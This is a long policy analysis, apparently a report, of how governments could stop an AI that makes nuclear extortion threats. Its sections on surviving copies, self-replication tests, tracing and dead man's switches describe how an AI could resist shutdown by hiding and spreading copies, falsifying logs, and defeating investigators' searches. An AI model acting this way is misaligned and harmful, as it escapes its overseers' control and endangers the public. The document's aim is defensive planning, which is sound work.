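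He argues that kidnappers may ignore a policy of refusing concessions because they don't know about it, don't believe it, or want something else, such as publicity. An AI would probably know about the policy, since it could read about it, but it might not believe it, because governments break their own rules. The Reagan administration, for example, secretly sold arms to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages in Lebanon. An AI might also turn to easier victims, as Argentine guerrillas did when they began kidnapping company executives after the government refused to deal with them.

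A policy that failed to deter an AI could make the threat worse. Sethi describes research by Cheng and Hoekstra on American states that widened the right to kill in self-defence. The laws did not measurably reduce burglary, robbery or aggravated assault, but murder and manslaughter rose by 7% to 9%, or 500 to 700 more deaths a year. Sethi suspects that many of these were killings by people who feared the other person would strike first. The comparison is distant, but a known policy of automatic shutdown could similarly lead an AI to hide copies of itself, set a shorter deadline or build a dead man's switch before making any demand.

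The timing of the government's announcement would matter a great deal. Schelling advises anyone who wants to appear immovable to do so before the other side commits to a threat. If the government announced its policy early, an AI might decide that nuclear extortion was not worth attempting. If the AI had already built a switch that it could no longer cancel, the same announcement would commit the government to triggering that switch.

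## Copies that a shutdown does not reach

A shutdown that surprised the AI and set nothing off could still fail by missing a copy. Premise 5 is that no copy remains that can carry out the threat or renew it. In July 2026, one version of OpenAI's research models was still running on the company's own computers six days after OpenAI reported shutting them all down. An AI trying to survive could have left copies in places its developer did not know about.

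The danger depends on what the shutdown missed. That might be stored weights, a running copy that knows nothing about the plot, a copy with the original's memory and credentials, or people and programs that already have instructions.

| Survivor | Can it carry out the original threat? | Can it start a new one? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | No | Only after someone runs them |
| A running copy without memory or credentials | No | Yes, if it has a reason to and finds new leverage |
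| A running copy with memory and credentials | Yes | Yes |
| People or programs already instructed | Yes, if they have everything they need | People can; a simple program can't |

A running copy without the original's memory could plan a new extortion, but so could any other equally capable model, and shutting down the original would not prevent that.

Gang members still at large after their leader's arrest similarly differ in whether they can carry out the plot. Someone who has the bomb and knows the date can go ahead without the leader, while someone who only lent a van probably can't. But each member usually has only part of what the plot needs, whereas a complete copy of an AI has everything the original had when it made the copy. Police can also estimate the size of a gang because its members meet, phone each other and share money, but the number of AI copies could change while investigators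 were counting them.

### How quickly an AI could copy itself

Sending weights takes as long as sending any other file of the same size. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second can send one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, in about 13 minutes. At one gigabit a second, it takes a little over two hours. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take more than four and a half days.

These times determine which shutdowns could interrupt a copy that the AI started making when it noticed something wrong. In the 35 seconds OpenAI needs to halt a job, a 10-gigabit link can carry about 44 gigabytes. That is only 4% of a one-terabyte model, which doesn't work without the rest of its weights. In 90 minutes, the AI could send the whole file six times. If each new copy began copying itself on arrival, one copy could become 64 in 80 minutes, although the AI would almost certainly run out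 of suitable computers first.

An AI that expected trouble would have little reason to wait until then. It could have sent its weights elsewhere weeks earlier, then updated the stored copy with its latest notes and passwords. If those came to 100 megabytes, sending them would take less than a tenth of a second on the fast link and 40 seconds on a home connection.

### What a copy needs in order to run

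A model as large as the leading ones needs expensive hardware. The best public figures are for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026 with publicly downloadable weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* puts the file at about 1.56 terabytes, which would take 21 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link. A widely used program for running such models has a stated minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips for this one, and NVIDIA (2026) lists the same number as its test hardware. Kimi (2026), the launch announcement, recommends 64 or more chips to run the model efficiently.

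Some closed models may be nearly twice as large. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, gives an estimate of more than 5 trillion parameters for some of them and notes that models of this size have to run in data centres, where their developers can more easily monitor and stop them. A hidden copy of such a model would need a server that few organisations own. Somebody, possibly the AI itself, would also have to pay for the server, and payments leave records.

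The hardware requirement protects better against a new threat than against the original one. Planning another extortion might take a frontier model, but sending a one-word order to an accomplice takes almost no intelligence. The AI could have left its credentials with a much smaller model, or with an ordinary program running on a cheap laptop.

### Openly released weights

If a company keeps its model's weights private, officials can start with a list of the computers where they should be, but no such list exists for a model that anyone can download. Users can remove the model's safeguards, share it and run it on private machines. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

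If the extortionist were running on Kimi K3, officials could never find every stored copy of its weights, but they would not need to. They would need to find the copies that also had the extortionist's memory and credentials. Open weights make those copies easier to create. Because the weights can already be downloaded all over the world, the AI would not have to send a terabyte of them to a new computer. Adding 100 megabytes of notes and passwords to an ordinary download would be enough to make a complete copy.

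Open models are only months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long open models took to match earlier frontier scores. On 3 December 2026, the newest Kimi model, K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177. AISI found a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

But most people who download the largest open models can't run them. According to a Mozilla report cited by Tom's Hardware, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the leading model on a widely used index of ability, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A copy hidden in somebody's office would therefore probably be much less capable than one in a data centre.

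### The chance of missing a copy

Suppose an AI has 100 copies and the authorities have a 2% chance of missing each one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. But if only three copies can carry out the threat, the chance that at least one of those survives is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. The authorities still have to search for all 100 unless they know which three to look for.

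The next table shows how these results change with the chance of missing each copy.

| Chance of missing each copy | At least one of 3 survives | At least one of 100 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 2% | 6% | 87% |
| 20% | 49% | Almost certain |

To keep the chance of missing at least one of 100 copies below 5%, the authorities could miss only about one copy in 2,000 on average. An AI could therefore make a complete shutdown very unlikely by making more copies. Giving every copy the means to carry out the threat would be riskier for the AI, because investigators who captured any one of them might learn where the weapon was.

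The 87% is too pessimistic because the authorities' misses would not be independent. If investigators had never heard of a particular cloud provider, they would miss every copy there. In the extreme case, either all 100 copies survive or none does, and the chance that at least one survives falls to 2%. Finding one copy may also help investigators find others, since the first machine may have records of where it sent data.

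An AI could reduce this advantage by spreading its copies among unrelated companies and countries, so that finding one copy would reveal as little as possible about the others. It would also have the most reason to hide the three copies that could carry out the threat.

If the authorities found the other 97 copies easily but had a 20% chance of missing each of those three, the risk of missing at least one would be 49%. Finding 97 of the 100 copies would therefore be weak evidence that they had found the three that mattered.

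### What tests of self-replication have found

Models have improved quickly on tests of whether they can copy themselves without human help. AISI tested five leading models in the third quarter of 2025 on the abilities that self-replication would require. It found that several were improving, but only in controlled and simplified environments.

In May 2026, the safety group Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which tested whether models could break into another computer and leave a working copy of a model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 6% of attempts, and its successor Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never succeeded, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 33% of attempts. These closed models installed a smaller open model, Qwen, because Palisade didn't have their own weights. Two Qwen models did copy themselves, in 19% and 33%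 of attempts.

Some of the copies made further copies. tportal's *AI modeli sami provaljivali u računala i širili se bez ljudske pomoći*, a Croatian news report, describes a run in which a model spread across computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single instruction. The researchers then stopped the run while the last copy was still active. A government following the process for withdrawing Fable might have shut down the first machine only after the model had reached the fourth country.

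Palisade had deliberately given the target computers security flaws. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and thought the models would do much worse against a company with even moderate monitoring. As far as O'Reilly knew, no AI model had yet copied itself in this way outside a test.

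More recent work from Anthropic has looked at models small enough to run on household electronics. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that models with up to 30 billion parameters can do many of the steps of self-replication but make mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to close this gap by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate. Anthropic also ran a 26-billion-parameter model, slowly, on 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each.

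GLM-5.2, a much larger open model, did complete the whole process. It spread to all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, objected that the researchers had told the models to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," he wrote in a post that Nolan quotes.

Kurtzer is right that the test doesn't show what would happen on well-protected networks. The instruction to spread is a less serious weakness here, because an AI already making nuclear threats would presumably have a motive to spread. Nobody has demonstrated a frontier model copying its own weights to a data centre and staying there unnoticed. This ability would threaten premise 5 more than any other an extortionist would want, and the published tests provide little evidence about it.

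### Finding the copies

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, takes the most pessimistic view of tracing. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write that tracking down rogue AIs "could be very difficult or effectively impossible". They think it would be fairly simple to shut down an AI that had spread only to a few easily located data centres, but are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread to large numbers of personal computers.

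They suggest tracing an AI by its network address or by features of the text it writes. They also propose stricter identity checks at cloud companies, banks and online job sites, which would make it harder for a copy to rent computers, receive money or hire people. Such checks would have to be in place before the AI needed those services.

O'Reilly is more optimistic. He told the Guardian that copying a large model would attract attention, because the AI would have to send 100 gigabytes through a company's network every time it broke into another machine. Watkins, another expert, says in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos currently needs too many resources to feasibly replicate itself. But Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade, thinks the world is rapidly approaching the point where nobody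 could shut down a rogue AI.

Much of this disagreement is about model size. O'Reilly and Watkins's argument is strong when the AI must move its own large weights across a monitored network. It is weaker for small models and for open models whose weights the AI doesn't have to move. It also applies only while weights are being copied. Stored weights generate no network traffic and use no computing power, so investigators would have to find them by searching disks or old transfer records.

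A copy might also stay inside the company that made it, though the company would at least own the computers it had to search. Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, describes a 2026 report for which METR studied how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta use their unreleased models. METR concluded that models could now run small "rogue deployments", in which they operate inside a company for their own purposes.

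If copies keep multiplying during the search, removing many of them may not reduce the total. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI on household devices to spread slowly, doubling in number over a period of days. If it doubled every three days, it would grow by about 26% a day, and authorities who removed 20% of the copies each day would only keep the number roughly constant. If they removed 40% a day, they could get from 1,000 copies to one in about 25 days, which might still be weeks after an extortionist's deadline.

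In an exercise held in Washington, an international shutdown failed to stop a rogue AI. The exercise used *AI 2027*, a published scenario about rapid progress in AI, and the players included well-known AI researchers and former officials. According to one player, the AI openly went rogue and the players shut it down internationally, which in the game meant unplugging all the servers. This took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. At the end, the players largely agreed that it would find a way to rebuild its power.

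This is one participant's recollection, and the players decided they had lost without playing out what the hidden AI would do. The scenario also assumed that an extremely capable AI could run on a few computers that nobody could find, which would be hard with today's largest models. The delay is more believable, because international agreement could easily take months, and the AI in the exercise used that time to hide. The participant also thought it had not helped that the players turned off every AI that might have been able to compete with the rogue one.

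### Takedowns of criminal networks

Police have long experience shutting down criminal operations that run on many computers in many countries. The people behind them often return, as they did after three of the best-known shutdowns.

| Network | What the authorities took or blocked | Arrests | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotet, January 2021 | Control of several hundred servers | Two people in Ukraine | About ten months later |
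| LockBit, February 2024 | 34 servers and more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts | Two people, in Poland and Ukraine | Five days later |
| Lumma, May 2025 | 2,300 web domains and the control panel | None reported | Within weeks; close to normal in two months |

Emotet was a network of infected computers that its operators rented to other criminals. In April 2021, German police used its seized servers to make the program delete itself from infected machines around the world. That November, another criminal network, TrickBot, began installing a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled. The clean-up had removed the running program, but somebody still had the code, much as somebody might still have an AI's weights after a shutdown.

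LockBit was an extortion business that locked victims' files, stole their data and demanded payment. Police from ten countries took over its website, but the group opened a new one within a week. In May 2024, American prosecutors charged a Russian, Dmitry Khoroshev, with running LockBit, but they did not have him in custody. The police operation still did lasting damage to the group. Britain's National Crime Agency, which led the operation, said that LockBit's average monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73%.

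Lumma is a program for stealing passwords and other data, which its developers rent to criminals. SecurityWeek reports that it had infected nearly 400,000 Windows computers in the two months before Microsoft and police forces acted against it in May. According to Cybersecurity Help's *Lumma infostealer returns after May police crackdown*, the operators said that someone had remotely wiped their central server but not seized it, so they could start restoring the service at once. Trend Micro's data show that Lumma targeted only slightly fewer of the security company's customers in May, and the number returned to its usual level over June and July. *LummaStealer activity spikes post-law enforcement disruption* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Lumma was active again in early 2026. DanaBot, another network disrupted by a takedown in May, took six months to come back, according to ThaiCERT's *DanaBot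 Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025).

Takedowns probably fail less often than these cases suggest, since security companies have more to write about when a network returns than when it stays down. The authorities would also have an advantage in shutting down an AI. Lumma's developers could buy new servers and carry on after police blocked the old ones, but seizing every machine that an AI was running on would remove the operator along with the equipment.

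But police can count a takedown as a success if it greatly reduces crime, such as by cutting ransomware attacks by 73%, while stopping 73% of an AI's copies might leave a nuclear threat fully intact. A temporary shutdown could still give the authorities time to find a bomb. Lumma's operators were partly unable to act for two months. If a shutdown stopped an extortionist from acting for even that long, the authorities would have far longer to search than the three days they needed to find David Dale's uranium.

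### Whether a surviving copy is the same extortionist

Suppose that a week after a shutdown, a copy of the AI sends the government a message repeating the original demand. Whether the copy is the same AI matters less to officials than whether it poses the same threat, is as credible and has the same motive as the original. It may match the original in some of these ways but not others.

The copy can continue the threat only if it has the means to carry it out. If accomplices are waiting for an order from a certain account and the copy has the password, they may never learn that the original was shut down. If the shutdown also cancelled that password, the copy might know the whole plan but be unable to act on it. It could try to contact the accomplices another way, but they would have good reason to suspect that the message came from the police.

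Officials would have a similar doubt about the message, because news of a shutdown could easily attract hoaxers. The copy could show that it knew something from the original's private messages. This would rule out an ordinary hoaxer, but not someone who had stolen those messages.

The shutdown would also affect what officials believed. If the original had claimed that a bomb would explode when it stopped, and none had, they would have less reason to believe the copy's next claim. If it had claimed that nobody could shut down every copy, they would have to admit that it was right. When the LockBit gang returned, its promises looked worthless because police had found stolen data from victims who had paid to have it deleted. The National Crime Agency also said that LockBit had filled its new website with old victims to appear busier than it was. A surviving copy with no weapon could similarly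 pretend that nothing had changed.

The copy's motive is harder to predict. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that a language model, unlike any living organism, can reduce its mutation rate to zero. An identical copy would keep any tendency that training put into the weights. If such a tendency led the original to extortion, every identical copy would have it too, even one with no memory of the plot.

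But copies with identical weights can have different aims. SecurityWeek describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave three instances of the same Claude model conflicting tasks on a shared piece of software. None knew at first that the others existed. Within four hours, each had concluded that the others were deliberately obstructing it, and they were disabling one another's accounts and programs. If the AI making the threats was following a criminal's orders, a copy that somebody else started without its memory would have no reason to continue the plot.

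A copy with the original's memory would be much more likely to continue, because it would remember the goal and how far the plan had got. But it would also remember, or could learn from the news, that making demands had led to a shutdown. If it cared more about its own survival than about the concession, it might stay hidden and let the threat lapse. The writer of the 1975 New York letter, who was never identified, may have made a similar choice. If officials heard nothing more after a shutdown, they would not know whether they had stopped every copy or one had decided to keep quiet.

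## Securing the weapon as well as stopping the AI

While the FBI looks for a nuclear extortionist, NEST looks for the device. If it finds one, specialists render it safe so that it cannot detonate. In the Union Oil case of 1975, scientists searched the company's property while agents traced the author of the extortion letter. Shutting down an AI corresponds only to catching the suspect.

Because no extortionist has had a working bomb, the teams have done both jobs together mainly in exercises. In a 1988 exercise in California, according to Reed, imaginary attackers struck a convoy, stole an American weapon and took hostages. The players had to search, negotiate and make the weapon safe. In Jackal Cave, a 2001 exercise, special forces were to seize a mock device and the nuclear squad was to disable it. Richelson reports that the exercise involved more than 500 people and 62 aircraft and ended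 early because of the September terrorist attacks.

A successful exercise is limited evidence that a real operation would succeed. In October 1994, about 850 people took part in an exercise in New Orleans in which a fictional terrorist group had hidden nuclear devices. The official report was positive, but Richelson recounts that Rear Admiral Charles Beers, the senior Energy Department official directly responsible for NEST, questioned the exercise's integrity and credibility and asked for a full review of the team.

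### Measures at the weapon's end

If the weapon belongs to a government, most of its protection is in place before any threat arrives. Guards keep it in their custody. *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*, a paper from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, lists three more safeguards. Permissive action links are coded devices that someone must activate before the weapon can fire. Physical "arm/safe" switches prevent a detonation even if other safety steps fail. Under the two-person rule, nobody can launch or detonate a weapon alone.

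These safeguards work equally well however many copies of the AI exist, and even if no one knows who is behind the threat. But they protect only weapons that have them. Accomplices who built their own device would have no reason to fit a lock the government could control, so the best protection against them is to guard the nuclear material.

Governments can also separate nuclear command from outside networks. Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* describes proposals to isolate launch systems physically from networks that run analytical AI. Intelligence would reach command centres only through one-way links and human operators. This would be hard to do thoroughly. According to the Arms Control Association, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate nuclear command systems, and many other networks and sensors connect to them.

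A one-way link would also do little against deception, since a false report can travel in the permitted direction. Separation would not have prevented the 2026 mistake about the Chinese ship either. Ynetnews reports that the chatbot had combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases.

Human authorisation has wide support in principle. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* reports that seven nuclear-armed states have made statements in favour of human control: the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan. The Trump administration repeated the American commitment in May 2026. However, these states have not agreed on definitions or on limits to their use of AI in nuclear operations.

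In September 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* suggested that the major nuclear states discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that led towards nuclear escalation. It also recommended moving away from plans for prompt retaliation. This would be particularly useful against an AI that faked an attack, because people would have more time to discover the deception.

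### Reviewing nuclear systems for AI

A government that received a threat to its command system would want to know whether the AI could have reached that system. A fail-safe review could partly answer that in advance. This is a comprehensive, independent review of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems to find ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority.

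Isabelle Williams, a senior director at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues in the organisation's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that these reviews should be extended to AI. She argues that debate has focused too much on the launch decision. AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support, where it could affect how leaders interpret a warning or judge an enemy's intentions. It is unclear how much control humans have if leaders depend on an AI's assessment, or have so little time that they must.

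Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment is central and that engineers can test a technology adequately. Williams thinks AI may undermine all three assumptions. She adds that developers of advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

Each state can review its own weapons without a treaty. Congress ordered an American review in December 2021, and it ended in 2024. It was the first in more than 30 years, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI Advances Global Nuclear Fail-Safe in Beijing*. The review's findings on AI are probably out of date because AI has changed so much since 2024, and another 30-year gap would be far too long. A list of where a government uses AI in its nuclear systems would need updating whenever those uses changed. The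 list would also be valuable to an attacker, so officials would have to protect it as carefully as the systems themselves.

### Warning the other government

If an AI is trying to push two nuclear states into war, they can counter it most directly by talking to each other. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. A 1987 agreement added Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, and in 2013 Washington and Moscow extended the centers' role to cyber crises. On 31 October 2016, President Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election. This history comes from War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

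The United States and China have agreed to set up a similar channel for AI. At their September 2026 summit, Presidents Trump and Xi approved "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to a White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The two countries were still developing the AI channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).

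The US and China have to decide which incidents to report through the incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution said that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. An AI's threat to fake an attack might not meet a threshold written for hacked websites and hospital failures, so it would be sensible to include such threats explicitly.

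War on the Rocks points out that the channel has no means of verification or enforcement. A rival might suspect that a warning about an AI was a trick to cover a real attack. But even a warning that isn't fully believed could be useful if it makes the other government check its evidence before raising its alert level.

Some of that evidence is physical and hard for an outside AI to fake. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) explains that software could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, and could spot readings that suggest a faulty sensor. These checks would help against a forged report of a launch, but would help less if the AI claimed that a rival was secretly preparing to attack, because judging that claim requires political and military context.

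### Contain, neutralise, recover

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) gives the fullest published plan for the order of a response. It covers AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If control can be regained, the authorities under this plan first contain the AI by restricting the infrastructure it depends on, such as data centres, networks and power. They then neutralise the threat, and only afterwards lift the restrictions and recover.

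The severity of the incident determines how much they restrict.

| Class | What the authorities restrict | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring; isolating particular systems |
| 1 | Important parts of the infrastructure | Closing cloud regions; disrupting networks |
| 2 | Critical infrastructure over a wide area | Emergency shutdown of power and production |

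Gruetzemacher proposes that authorities use a class of measures only when the incident threatens about as much damage as the measures would cause. Class 2 measures would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people, so one hidden bomb could not justify them. It might justify a limited Class 1 response, such as closing one cloud region. A credible threat to start a nuclear war could justify much more drastic measures.

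The framework also distinguishes accidents, which automatic circuit breakers can interrupt, from an AI that intentionally resists control. An AI that makes nuclear threats belongs in the second category. Against such an AI, officials would escalate deliberately and keep each restriction in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

Neutralising comes before lifting containment because a contained AI may still be running but cut off, or dormant and able to restart when restrictions ease. If officials reconnected everything at that point, they would face the same threat again, and the AI might have learned from its failed attempt.

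This sequence suits a live threat because containment stops the AI from giving the command, and the authorities can then look for its copies and accomplices. But the framework assumes that successful containment limits the damage, which is false if the weapon has a timer or a dead man's switch.

For nuclear extortion, it therefore helps to treat the weapon and the AI as separate threats. If there is a dead man's switch, the authorities should make the weapon safe before they contain the AI. The rule about lifting containment may also need an exception, because officials who discover a switch after containing the AI might have to reconnect it before they have neutralised either threat.

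### When to secure each kind of leverage

Whether securing the weapon should come before, during or after shutdown depends on what connects the weapon to the AI.

| Leverage | What to secure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Accomplices waiting for an order | The device | With shutdown if its location is known, otherwise straight after |
| Accomplices or a switch that will act on silence | The device | Before shutdown |
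| A device set for a fixed date | The device | As soon as possible, whenever shutdown happens |
| Influence over a command system | The affected part of the system | Before shutdown or with it |
| False evidence not yet sent | The other government's trust in its sources | Before shutdown if a warning is quick, otherwise with it |
| False evidence already circulating | Both governments' beliefs | At once, without waiting for shutdown |
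| A false claim | Nothing, though nobody knows this yet | In any order |

A command system is unusual because the threatened government may own it, so its engineers could disconnect a suspect component and switch to a backup without finding the AI. They would have to make sure the backup did not have the same fault, and an AI watching the component might notice its removal. They would also have to avoid alarming rivals, who could mistake sudden changes in nuclear command for preparations to attack.

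### Three ways to handle the same threat

Suppose an AI says that two accomplices have a nuclear device in a city, and gives the government six days to meet its demands. Investigators have located the AI's computers but not the device. They don't know whether the accomplices are waiting for an order or have instructions to set off the device if they hear nothing for a day.

Officials could shut the AI down at once. This would give it the least time to notice the investigation, and a successful shutdown would stop it from sending its accomplices an order. But officials would lose any clues that further messages might have provided. If the accomplices have been told to act when the AI goes silent, police would have one day to find them.

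Officials could instead keep the AI talking while they look for the device, and shut the AI down only after they have secured it. Each message might help them trace the accomplices, and an accomplice arrested quietly might explain the instructions. But the AI could still give the order to detonate at any point, including during a raid to seize the device.

The remaining possibility is to search in secret, then raid the device, arrest both accomplices and stop the AI at the same moment. If the shutdown worked, the AI could not respond to the raid. But several agencies would have to keep the plan secret and act on time. If the device was not where they expected, they would already have silenced the AI.

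The next table compares the risk of an explosion under each plan. It assumes that the device is real and that the accomplices do as they were told. As in the earlier calculation, shutdown works 90% of the time, and a failed attempt provokes the AI into giving the order half the time. The other assumptions are also invented:

- Police have a 30% chance of finding the device in the day after a shutdown.
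- A secret search carries a 10% risk that the AI discovers it and gives the order.
- The raid has a 20% chance of missing the device, and an AI that is still running then gives the order half the time.

| Plan | Accomplices waiting for an order | Accomplices told to act after a day's silence |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | 5% | 68% |
| Secure the device first, while talking | 19% | 19% |
| Do everything at the same moment | 11% | 22% |

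Immediate shutdown is the best plan unless the accomplices will act when the AI goes silent, in which case it is by far the worst. On these figures, officials should choose it only if they put the chance of that below about 11%. Between 11% and 71%, acting against everything at once is safest. Above 71%, they should secure the device first.

The choice also depends on how well investigators can hide the search. If the AI had a 30% chance of discovering the search and giving the order, instead of 10%, immediate shutdown would be the best plan unless the accomplices were more than about 47% likely to act if the AI went silent.

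The table leaves out the most likely case, in which the device doesn't exist. A plan to secure the device before stopping the AI would then never get to stopping the AI. Officials would need to decide in advance when to stop waiting, leaving enough time before the deadline to shut the AI down and evacuate people. If several days of thorough searching found nothing, the device would at least be less likely to exist, which would make a late shutdown less dangerous.

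### Deciding that the threat is over

An AI may still be a threat even if it goes silent after a shutdown and computer records show no sign of it. According to VOA, the agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a real device remains with someone able to set it off. If that person had a 70% chance of staying quiet for a month anyway, a month of silence would lower the officials' estimate only to about 15%. A search with a 90% chance of finding a real device would, if it found nothing, lower the estimate from 20% to about 2.4%. Officials would therefore learn much more from searching for the weapon than from listening for the AI.

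The authorities would have the strongest reason to declare the threat over if they had the weapon and knew there was only one. They might confirm this by questioning accomplices separately, checking the AI's records and taking an inventory of any missing nuclear material. If the AI had influence over a command system, engineers would have to find and reverse its changes. If it had used deception, both governments would have to correct their information and return their forces to normal alert before declaring the threat over.

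Officials may never be able to prove that a threat was a bluff, even if it probably was. They could reasonably stand down after a thorough search if no nuclear material was missing and investigators had found no accomplices, payments or deliveries that supported the AI's story. A deadline that passed without an explosion would be further evidence of a bluff, though weaker if the AI had a reason to wait.

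After a national shutdown like Afghanistan's, officials should restore emergency services and hospitals first, even while some doubt remains. Gruetzemacher recommends restarting computers in a restricted "safe mode" for checks before they return to normal use. Replacing the network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence, but he thinks governments are unlikely to accept the cost unless the damage has been close to existential.

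Restoring service in stages might reveal a surviving copy of the AI if it resumed its activity too early, but a copy could also wait until the last stage. Officials can reduce that danger by permanently cancelling the AI's credentials and closing the accounts it used to reach its accomplices. These measures can stay in place with almost no harm to the public, whereas every extra day without phones or hospital networks does more harm.
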